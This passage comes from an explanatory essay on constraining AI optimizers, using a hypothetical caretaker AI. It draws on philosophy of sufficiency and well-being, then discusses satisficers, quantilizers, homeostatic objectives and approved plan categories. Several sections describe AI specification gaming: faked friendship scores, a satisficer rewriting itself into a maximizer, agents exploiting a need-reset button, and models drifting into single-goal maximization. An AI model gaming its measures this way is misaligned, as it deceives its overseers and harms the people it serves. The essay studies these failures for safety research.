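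Knight argues that this kind of absolute priority demands too much because it neglects the size of benefits and the number of people who would receive them. He suggests weighing sufficiency against other considerations. His objection also applies to a floor in an optimizer, which has the same absolute priority. Larry Temkin's reply to Crisp, *Egalitarianism defended* (2003), disputes the Beverly Hills case, which is also a challenge to egalitarians.

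Crisp thinks benefits above the threshold still have value. The wine makes people's lives better, and he finds it plausible that above the threshold we should maximize total welfare. If hedonism is true, the caretaker does roughly that. If friendship is also part of welfare, an eleventh unit of friendship counts for Crisp but not for the caretaker.

#### Casal's two theses

The philosopher Paula Casal distinguished two claims that sufficientarians often make together. The positive thesis is that it's important for people to live above some threshold. The negative thesis is that once people do, certain other principles of distribution, such as equality and priority for the worse off, stop mattering. In *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Farrelly (2007) summarizes Casal's conclusion that sufficiency can supplement those principles but can't replace them.

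Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, gives the example of feeding a starving stranger. Once he has enough to eat, sufficiency gives no further reason to help him, but other principles may. She also describes a version of sufficientarianism on which benefiting someone becomes abruptly less important at the threshold but still matters above it, whereas an optimizer with a floor gives no weight to benefits above the floor.

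So a caretaker that cuts someone's friendship from 40 to 10 can't justify this by the positive thesis, which is no objection to having more. Even the negative thesis gives it little support. Casal originally defined it as a rejection of egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning above the threshold, and *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that we should interpret it as a response to those two views. A person can reject both kinds of reasoning and still think it bad to take away 30 units of friendship for a little more pleasure.

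### Nussbaum's ten thresholds

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's theory of justice comes closest to a list of floors. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, argues that a decent political order must bring every citizen up to a threshold in ten areas:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes planning one's own life
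- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

The thresholds apply to capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something. A fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. Nussbaum therefore wants governments to give adults the opportunity to be healthy without forcing them to live healthily.

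A country can't make up for the lack of one capability with a lot of another, or with money. Nussbaum includes play, which the caretaker's designers forgot. She defends it by pointing to women who come home from a job to do all the housework and childcare, which leaves them little chance for friendship, politics or looking after their health. She also thinks play is part of what makes a life worthwhile.

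But Nussbaum calls her approach a partial theory of justice. Reaching all ten thresholds is necessary, and "justice may well require more". For some capabilities, a minimum isn't enough. A country that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them, however many votes they had. For housing, though, she thinks a decent, ample home may be enough even if some people have better ones.

People also need to be able to count on what they have. Nussbaum takes this idea from Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit and applies it to Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat. A loan from Vasanti's brothers gave her new opportunities for work and health care, but they could demand the money back at any time. A later loan from SEWA, a women's organization, was secure as long as she kept working and making her payments. Under the caretaker, only the first 10 units of friendship are secure, so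 someone who has 40 loses the other 30 as soon as the caretaker finds a better use for them.

#### Agnostic principles and indifferent optimizers

*Why not More Equality?* distinguishes being agnostic about inequalities above a threshold from being indifferent to them. For example, the philosopher Liam Shields offers a sufficiency principle that doesn't cover these inequalities and needs a second principle, such as an egalitarian or utilitarian one, to deal with them.

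Nussbaum left open what justice requires beyond her thresholds. An optimizer with minimum thresholds can't leave this open, because once a threshold is met, it gives no weight to further gains in any good that its objective leaves out. A designer who adds her list of capabilities to a pleasure maximizer as minimums settles the question, because beyond those minimums the system pursues only pleasure.

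Of these philosophers, Frankfurt came closest to saying that enough is all that matters, and he set the standard for enough quite high. The others combined their thresholds with other principles or left room for such principles. Their work is good support for having floors but much weaker support for a system that treats floors as all it owes people.

### Small amounts of everything

The square-root and geometric-mean scores depend only on how much of each good a person has. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. In his example, a beautiful object and mere consciousness may each have little value alone, but being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable.

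Nussbaum makes a similar point about practical reason and affiliation, which she thinks should run through all the other capabilities. She says people who eat well but have no say in their own nutrition are "being taken care of the way we take care of infants". The caretaker could give someone 10 units of health by planning all her meals and 10 units of autonomy by letting her choose her clothes. This would meet both floors, but she'd have no autonomy over her health.

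This also helps explain why a life at every minimum can seem worse than its score. A scholar with 50 units of knowledge and 10 of everything else has the same sum of square roots and the same geometric mean as the caretaker's plan with five floors. Yet many people would admire the scholar's life, presumably because the scholar chose to devote it to knowledge.

Some goods may also be worth little below a certain amount. Suppose two people need 15 units of friendship to trust each other, and anything less makes them only acquaintances. A floor of 10 then uses up 10 units without producing a friend, when 5 more would have produced one. An optimizer makes a mistake like this much more harmful, because it never goes above the floor by accident.

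The order of events may matter as well. David Velleman compared a life that starts badly and steadily improves with one that starts well and steadily declines. Many people think the improving life is better, even if both contain the same total of good and bad moments. A hedonist might answer that these people are imagining the pleasures of hope and pride in the improving life, which the total should already include. If the shape of a life matters in itself, boundary-hugging is a poor way to provide a good shape. Someone whose knowledge stays at 10 from age 20 to age 70 meets the floor throughout but makes no progress. Someone whose companion changes every January could have 10 units of friendship each year without any friendship lasting longer than a year.

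Crisp gives two cases that show why both a person's whole life and their welfare at a given moment matter. In the first, you have a spare cinema ticket. Rich's welfare is usually 100 but has dropped to 10 today because of a bad headache, while Poor is always at 10. Crisp thinks compassion favors giving the ticket to Poor. In the second, Rich has had an excellent life but is now dying in pain at a level of 5, and Poor is at 30. Here he thinks compassion favors relieving Rich's pain. Designers who agree would need floors both for people's lives as a whole and for their welfare at any given time.

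### Wanting only the minimum

If desire theorists are right about well-being, the caretaker could also satisfy people's desires by changing them. Suppose a woman wants 30 units of friendship and has 10. The caretaker could provide the other 20, or it could spend 1 unit persuading her that 10 is plenty. If only her present desires count, both plans satisfy her completely. If discontent reduced her pleasure, the caretaker would favor persuasion because it takes far fewer resources.

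People also lower their hopes to fit their circumstances when no AI is involved. Nussbaum (2014) calls the results "pessimistic adaptive preferences". Because preferences can be distorted, she doesn't base her list of capabilities on what people currently want. In *Creating Capabilities*, she notes that many people with severe cognitive disabilities could probably be satisfied without an education, but she still thinks a society fails to respect a child with Down syndrome if it doesn't develop the child's mind.

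Desire theorists can reply by counting only the desires a person would have if she knew the facts and nobody had manipulated her. They can also count the desires she had before the caretaker intervened, including any desire not to have her mind changed in this way. But all desires have causes. A friend who takes someone to her first opera may change what she wants for the rest of her life, and few people would call that manipulation. Desire theorists have to explain how the caretaker's persuasion differs.

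The caretaker could also create new desires that are easy to satisfy. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that is always plentiful and causes an intense craving for another dose every morning. If each satisfied desire makes a life better, addiction to this drug would make it much better. Parfit thought most people would disagree, and he considered counting only desires about one's life as a whole. That excludes the daily craving, but a persuasive enough caretaker could change people's desires about their whole lives too.

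In any of these versions, a floor on friendship gives the woman some protection because it doesn't depend on what she wants. She keeps her 10 units even if the caretaker convinces her that she'd be happy with none, but the floor doesn't protect her desire for the other 20.

### Inside the experience machine

The plan without floors resembles Nozick's experience machine, in which the user floats in a tank while scientists stimulate her brain. She picks her experiences from a large library and comes out every two years to choose more.

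Nozick thought people would have good reasons to refuse. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and it's hard to say whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. They may also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have designed. If he's right, scoring zero on knowledge and friendship is a real loss, even though the person feels as if she has both.

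A hedonist can accept that people would refuse to plug in but deny that refusing is good for them. People may refuse because they worry that the machine will break down, or simply because they prefer the life they know. In a 2010 study by the philosopher Felipe De Brigard, people imagined learning that they were already in such a machine, and many chose to stay. This suggests that attachment to one's present life explains at least some of the reluctance to plug in. People may also value real achievements for their own sake because achievements have usually brought pleasure.

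On this hedonist's view, the floors themselves cause the loss. Five floors of 10 cut a person's well-being from 100 to 50, and every further unit of friendship makes her worse off if it takes a unit away from pleasure. Boundary-hugging then limits the damage, since it provides only the required minimum of goods that don't matter in themselves. The equal split would reduce her well-being by 83 percent because it mistakenly treats those goods as mattering in themselves.

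The reply weakens Nozick's argument without showing that hedonism is true. It also leaves out that Nozick's person decides whether to plug in, whereas the caretaker without floors would put her on the machine whether she agreed or not, as long as her objections didn't reduce her pleasure.

### How high to set the floors

A designer who doesn't know which theory is true can compare the loss from each floor level under each theory. The table makes this comparison for equal floors for all five goods other than pleasure. Each entry is a percentage of the best score achievable with 100 units.

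| Floor under each good | Pleasure alone | Sum of square roots | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 13% |
| 5 | 75% | 81% | 47% |
| 10 | 50% | 93% | 78% |
| 15 | 25% | 99% | 98% |

Requiring the first unit of each good reduces pleasure by only 5 percent and raises the sum of square roots from 41 to 60 percent of its maximum. Each later unit reduces pleasure by the same amount but adds less to the square-root score. Raising the minimum from 10 to 15 units halves pleasure and adds only 6 points to that score, though it adds 20 to the geometric mean.

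If the designer considers the three theories equally likely and averages the percentages, the best floor is about 13. If she gives hedonism a 50 percent chance of being true and each of the others 25 percent, the best floor drops to about 6. A cautious designer who wants to avoid a terrible result on any theory might instead choose a floor of a little over 7, which secures about 63 percent of the best possible score on all three.

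These figures assume that the best result on each theory is equally valuable. Philosophers have no agreed way to compare a loss of pleasure, if hedonism is true, with a loss of friendship, if it's false. The three formulas are also simplified versions of the theories. Under different assumptions, it still seems that some floor is better than none unless the designer is nearly certain of hedonism, and that the right level depends heavily on how likely she thinks hedonism is.

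The right level also depends on the total resources available. The table's percentages stay the same if resources and floors grow in proportion, so the best floor of 13 for 100 units becomes 130 for 1,000 units. Designers could make the floors rise automatically by requiring that a share of resources go to each good, as long as the caretaker actually had to turn that share into the good.

Nussbaum would set thresholds high enough to be "aspirational but not utopian". A level that looks out of reach may be achievable. For example, poor parents in India often kept their children out of school because the family needed their wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost wages, so families no longer had to choose between food and education. An optimizer seeking the cheapest way to meet minimums for both would have a strong incentive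 to find plans like this.

High floors can still use up almost everything if some people are very hard to help. Suppose 100 people share 10,000 units and have floors of 13 under each of the five goods. Bringing 99 of them up to all five floors takes 6,435 units. The last person has a rare disease and needs 3,500 units to reach the health floor, plus 52 for the other four goods. That leaves a total of 13 units of pleasure to share among all 100 people. If the designers think this is too great a sacrifice, they have to lower the health floor for everyone or allow an exception for cases like this one.

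## Changing the optimizer instead of the constraints

Designers could change how the caretaker searches or what it searches for, instead of adjusting the floors again. Few such changes help with all three causes of failure, which are low floors, false measures and missing goods.

### Stopping at good enough

Suppose the caretaker satisfices on pleasure with a target of 30 units and keeps its four floors of 10. Meeting the target and the floors takes 70 of its 100 units. It could put the other 30 into play, friendship or more pleasure, or leave them unused. Its choice depends on the order in which it considers plans. If it starts with plans that people have used before, it may well stop at a decent one. If it starts with the plans that use the fewest units, it will stop at the scripted phone calls, which produce a friendship score of 10 with 1 unit, and it will leave 39 units unused.

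So a satisficing caretaker gains nothing by cutting friendship to 10, faking it or taking play away, but it also gains nothing by avoiding these things.

Stuart Armstrong, who imagined the vase-breaking robot, described a bigger problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a target. If it can rewrite its own code, it can reach the target by becoming a maximizer, because a maximizer's decisions produce at least as much expected utility as a satisficer's unless others punish it for being a maximizer. When the task is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting may be the easiest plan that reaches the target.

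A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, who goes on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she can meet her target by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

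Sally has to change because she can't otherwise reach her target. The caretaker can easily reach 30 units of pleasure, so it doesn't have to change. But other commenters pointed out that a satisficer might also build a maximizer to do the work, and that the maximizer could keep going after the satisficer was satisfied.

It also matters whether the target applies to expected pleasure or to pleasure itself. A plan with a 1 percent chance of 3,000 units and a 99 percent chance of none has an expected value of 30, so it would meet a target for expected pleasure. Designers can exclude such gambles by capping the pleasure counted in each outcome at 30 and having the caretaker maximize the expected value. The caretaker is then a maximizer again, and it may use its spare units to raise the chance of reaching 30 from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, much as Armstrong's version of this agent obsessively counts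 the paperclips it has already made.

*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some variable equal a target, so they gain nothing by overshooting it. But many plans would give the caretaker's people an expected 30 units of pleasure, and the caretaker's designers would still need a way to choose among them.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

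Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that chooses plans partly at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of plans that its designers trust, such as the plans a human would be likely to make. It ranks these plans by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent.

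Suppose human carers with 100 units would give people between 10 and 40 units of pleasure, with every amount in that range equally likely, and split the rest evenly among the other five goods. Their average plan has 25 units of pleasure and 15 of each other good. A caretaker that quantilizes over these plans with q = 0.1 picks one with 37 to 40 units of pleasure. On average it provides 38.5 units of pleasure and 12.3 of each other good. One of those goods is play, which the caretaker provides even though the designers never listed it, because the human carers would provide it.

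#### Why bad plans stay unlikely

Write D(a) for the chance that the trusted distribution produces plan a, and Q(a) for the chance that the quantilizer picks it. The top plans have a combined chance of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's chance by q to make them add up to 1. It gives plans outside the top fraction no chance at all, and a plan on the boundary gets only part of its share. So for every plan,

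Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If carers would choose a disastrous plan 1 time in 100,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most 1 time in 1,000. This holds even if the plan scores highest on the objective, in which case a maximizer would choose it every time.

The same reasoning limits the average harm. If plan a does some hidden harm c(a) that is never negative and that the objective misses, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

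A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. Taylor proved that no other method with the same guarantee scores better on the objective. When each plan a can have a probability of at most D(a)/q, a quantilizer achieves the highest possible expected score by giving the top plan its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

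Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as one way to guard against agents whose values are almost right. In the earlier example of a spike covering a billionth of all states, a 0.01-quantilizer whose base distribution weights all states equally would have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of landing on the spike.

Quantilizing also partly answers Armstrong. Handing the job to a maximizer can be a good way to satisfice, but MIRI points out that it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If such plans are rare in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer rarely chooses them.

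A rough version is easy to build. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing N plans from the trusted distribution and taking the best. Any given plan is then at most N times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw, because it has N chances to turn up. A language model trained to imitate people could supply the plans.

#### What the bound costs and assumes

The quantilizing caretaker gives up more than 20 of the 60 units of pleasure that a maximizer would deliver. Reducing q from 10 percent to 1 percent raises average pleasure only from 38.5 to 39.85, while the limit on harm rises from 10 times the carers' level to 100 times. The caretaker can't reach 60 with any q, because no carer would choose such a plan. It also can't discover a treatment that no carer would think of.

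The guarantee also depends on how good the trusted distribution is. Quantilizing protects people against fakes that are rare among humans, but it can make common ones universal. Suppose 2 percent of carers already use scripted phone calls, and the resources this saves give their plans the highest pleasure scores. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then uses scripted calls every time.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a harm occurs only if a carer makes the same 1-in-100,000 mistake on three consecutive days. If the days are independent, the chance for a human is 1 in 10¹⁵. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses afresh each morning can make the mistake 100 times more likely each day, and the harm a million times more likely. Quantilizing over whole three-day plans would limit the increase in the harm's probability to a factor of 100. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly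 in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines another assumption, that the objective can underrate a plan only by a limited amount. Without that limit, human plans might look harmless on average only because a few hugely beneficial ones offset many harmful ones, and a quantilizer might pick just the harmful ones. Carey proves that in this case only imitating the humans keeps a guarantee. If instead the objective can overrate a plan only by a limited amount but can underrate one by any amount, either imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

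*When to use quantilization* also finds mixed support for quantilizing, which beats imitation when some plans are both fairly common and much better than average. Otherwise, imitation is usually best.

#### Three tests in simulated games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulations where the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the designer wanted a car to reach a finish line but rewarded it for being far to the right, and an optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, the designer wanted the agent to travel but rewarded it for leaning forward, and an optimizer leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball player scored points by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely.

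The quantilizers learned from the better attempts by human players, with 380 to 3,835 attempts recorded per game. They beat the optimizers on the designer's real measure in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better in the leaning task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those two, pinball, was the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee, so the theory predicted the results poorly. One reason may be that the agents could only approximate a true quantilizer from a limited number of human attempts.

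### Diminishing returns in the objective

Designers could also keep full optimization and change the objective. Suppose the caretaker has no floors and maximizes the sum of square roots, but only over the five goods its designers remembered. Moving a unit from a good with more to a good with less always raises this sum, so the best plan gives each of the five goods 20 units and still gives play nothing.

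This fixes the problem of low floors very well if all five goods matter. Friendship doubles from 10 to 20, and with 1,000 units it would rise to 200 without anyone revising a floor. A hedonist would object that pleasure has dropped from 60 to 20.

But false measures become much more dangerous. A caretaker with a friendship floor of 10 spends 1 unit on scripted calls and stops, because further points add nothing. With the square-root objective, every extra point raises the total. If a scripted point always takes a tenth of a unit of resources, the best plan puts 71 units into calls and gets a friendship score of 714, though nobody has a friend. The other four listed goods get 7.1 units each, which is below the old floors.

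Floors of 10 under knowledge, autonomy and health would limit the damage to those goods, but the caretaker would still spend about 64 units on calls. So a good that designers can't measure well may be safer if they protect it with a floor than if they include it in the objective, even though the floor protects less of it when the measure is accurate.

### Targets that penalize excess

An AI with a homeostatic objective tries to keep each good near a target, much as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room is warm enough. It loses points for too much of a good as well as too little. For example, it might minimize the sum of the squared differences between the amount of each good and its target.

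Suppose the targets are 30 units for pleasure and 15 each for knowledge, friendship, autonomy and health. Meeting them takes 90 units. The caretaker has no use for a 31st unit of pleasure, so it has no reason to take one from friendship. It also has no reason to replace real friendship with scripted calls, since it has enough units to provide real friendship.

That changes when resources are tight. Suppose an illness doubles the resources needed to provide each unit of health. Meeting every target without faking now takes 105 units, but the caretaker can still meet them all by faking at least 5.6 of the 15 points of friendship. Play still depends on what the caretaker happens to do with spare units, as it did under satisficing. People whose friendship target is too low get no more than the target, even when providing more would take no extra resources.

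A homeostatic agent is still an optimizer, but it has a limited amount to gain. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a proof that if an agent's reward is the reduction in its distance from a set point, maximizing the reward is equivalent to minimizing that distance.

#### An agent with a button that satisfies its needs

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether that limit prevents cheating. Agents in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for finishing, they had three needs, which were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. An agent's total drive D was the sum of the squares of its needs, so it started at 0.75. At each step the agent earned the amount by which D fell. Over T steps these rewards add up to

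(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75.

However often an agent satisfied its needs, it could never earn more than 0.75 this way.

Metoyer then gave the agents a button that reset all three needs to zero, much as a scripted call raises a friendship score without creating friendship. The best strategy was to press it once or twice and then finish the task, which gave about twice as much reward as satisfaction alone. The agents didn't learn this strategy. They solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 with it. On a second task, success fell from 20 of 20 runs to none. The agents with the button moved almost at random and kept their needs low, collecting at least 93 percent of the available satisfaction on the first task.

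Penalizing the agents 0.1 for each button press fixed this in all 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 runs succeeded. Designers can use this remedy only if they know about the button.

Capping the reward limits what an agent can gain by cheating, but a learning agent may still settle for whatever satisfaction is easiest to get. Metoyer used one learning method on two small tasks. An optimizer that reliably found the best plan would have finished both, so the experiment is better evidence about how training can fail than about homeostatic objectives themselves. Metoyer also registered predictions before each main round of experiments and reported that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, which makes the main results easier to trust.

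#### Language models told to keep things in balance

Language models can have trouble with such targets even when they understand them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had models manage simple simulations over many steps. The tasks included harvesting a renewable resource sustainably, keeping one or more quantities near a target, and balancing several goals with diminishing returns. The models often behaved well at first but later tended to ignore the targets or maximize a single goal at the expense of the others.

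The models mostly managed a single target but had more trouble with two targets or with diminishing returns. A caretaker with five targets would face a problem more like the harder tasks. The first version of the study tested only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten trials of 100 steps per task. Both are small, old models by 2026 standards, so newer ones may do better. The result still shows that writing a balanced objective into a model's instructions doesn't guarantee balanced behavior.

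### Uncertain objectives and asking first

The designers might build their own uncertainty about the right objective into the caretaker. Peter Eckersley proposed deliberately giving AI systems uncertain objectives instead of a single fixed one.

Suppose the caretaker, again without floors, thinks it equally likely that only pleasure matters and that all six goods matter with diminishing returns. It scores each plan under each view as a percentage of the best possible score, then chooses the plan with the highest average. That plan provides about 86 units of pleasure and 2.8 of each of the other five goods. Play gets a share because one of the two views includes it. But the caretaker is still maximizing a fixed objective as hard as before, so any good that neither view includes gets nothing.

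Uncertainty about what its designers want is a better safeguard when the caretaker can ask them. Suppose replacing real friendship with scripted calls would gain it 9 units of pleasure, but it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its designers would consider this a disaster, equivalent to losing 400 units. Going ahead without asking has an expected loss of 0.05 × 400 = 20 units, which is more than the gain. Asking loses only 1 unit, so the caretaker asks. More generally, when its only alternatives are to go ahead or drop the plan, it gains by asking if the answer is worth more to it than what it loses by asking.

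This can catch a false measure that nobody anticipated, as long as the caretaker suspects something may be wrong. If it puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent, the expected loss is 0.4 units, so it goes ahead without asking. A caretaker that is wrongly confident therefore stops asking when its designers most need it to. It may also never think to ask about play.

Designers could instead require the AI to check every new kind of plan, however confident it is. Arbital grants that the heroin story might not end in disaster if the AI kept checking new plans with its users indefinitely, didn't deceive them and let them edit its goals, but advises against relying on this. The people it consults also have to recognize a bad plan. If they judge the caretaker by its friendship scores, they may approve the calls.

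### Allowing only approved kinds of plan

Yudkowsky suggests that designers let an AI use only the kinds of plan they have actively approved. He calls these approved kinds conservative categories. The usual approach to constraints lets the AI do anything that nobody has banned.

If the programmers in the heroin story had approved only organizing files, telling jokes and taking out the garbage, every drug and trick the AI discovered later would have been off-limits from the start.

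For the caretaker, designers might approve lessons with a teacher, visits to a doctor and meals with a friend. Scripted calls would then be off-limits unless they counted as an approved activity. A broad category such as "spending time talking with a friend" might include the calls, and an optimizer would search for such cases. A narrow one, such as meals of at least an hour with somebody the person chose, would leave fewer loopholes but also exclude many real friendships.

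The caretaker still picks the approved plan with the most pleasure, so if the approved activities can be combined in any amounts, people get only 10 units of each protected good and no play. Designers could instead approve whole ways of living that each include some play, but then they would be making many of the decisions they wanted the AI to make.

The drawback is that the caretaker can't use a good new idea, such as a cure that works in an unfamiliar way, until somebody approves it, and people may suffer in the meantime. A quantilizer is a softer version of the same idea, because it only picks plans that its trusted distribution could produce, but it doesn't use anyone's judgment about which rare plans are acceptable.

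### Competition from stronger optimizers

All of these designs give up some performance on the objective, so a designer who uses one may lose out to a rival who doesn't. If families choose a caretaker by the pleasure it reports, one that delivers 60 units will win customers from a quantilizer that delivers 38.5. If scripted calls raise the 60 to 69, the caretaker that cheats will win even more easily. Safer designs might then disappear from the market even if everyone agreed they were better for people.

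The pressure would be stronger on some parts of a design than on others. In the carers' example, cutting q from 10 percent to 1 percent adds only 1.35 units of pleasure, so a competitor has little to gain from it. Abandoning the human plans adds more than 20, so a company would be most tempted to drop that safeguard.

One reply is that a weaker optimizer isn't always worse for the customer. Carey's optimizers scored higher on the rewards they were given but lower on what the designer wanted. A family that can see whether a relative has real friends would choose the caretaker that provides them. But this reply holds only where buyers can judge results for themselves. The caretaker uses false measures because friendship is hard to observe, so a buyer may rely on the same score that the optimizer is exploiting.

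A rule that applies to everyone removes the competitive disadvantage of complying. The four-hour target covered every English hospital with an emergency department, so no hospital fell behind its neighbors by meeting it. Regulating an optimizer's method would be harder. Inspectors can check a hospital's waiting times in its records, but they can't tell from a single plan whether a quantilizer or a maximizer chose it. They would need access to the system itself, and the rule would have little effect on developers outside its jurisdiction.

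A limited optimizer may be good enough for most work. An AI that planned care as well as the best tenth of human carers, at a small fraction of their cost, would be valuable even if a stronger system could score higher. Taylor presented quantilizers as an alternative only for limited optimization. This argument is weakest in direct contests such as wars or financial trading, where a good plan can still lose to a better one.
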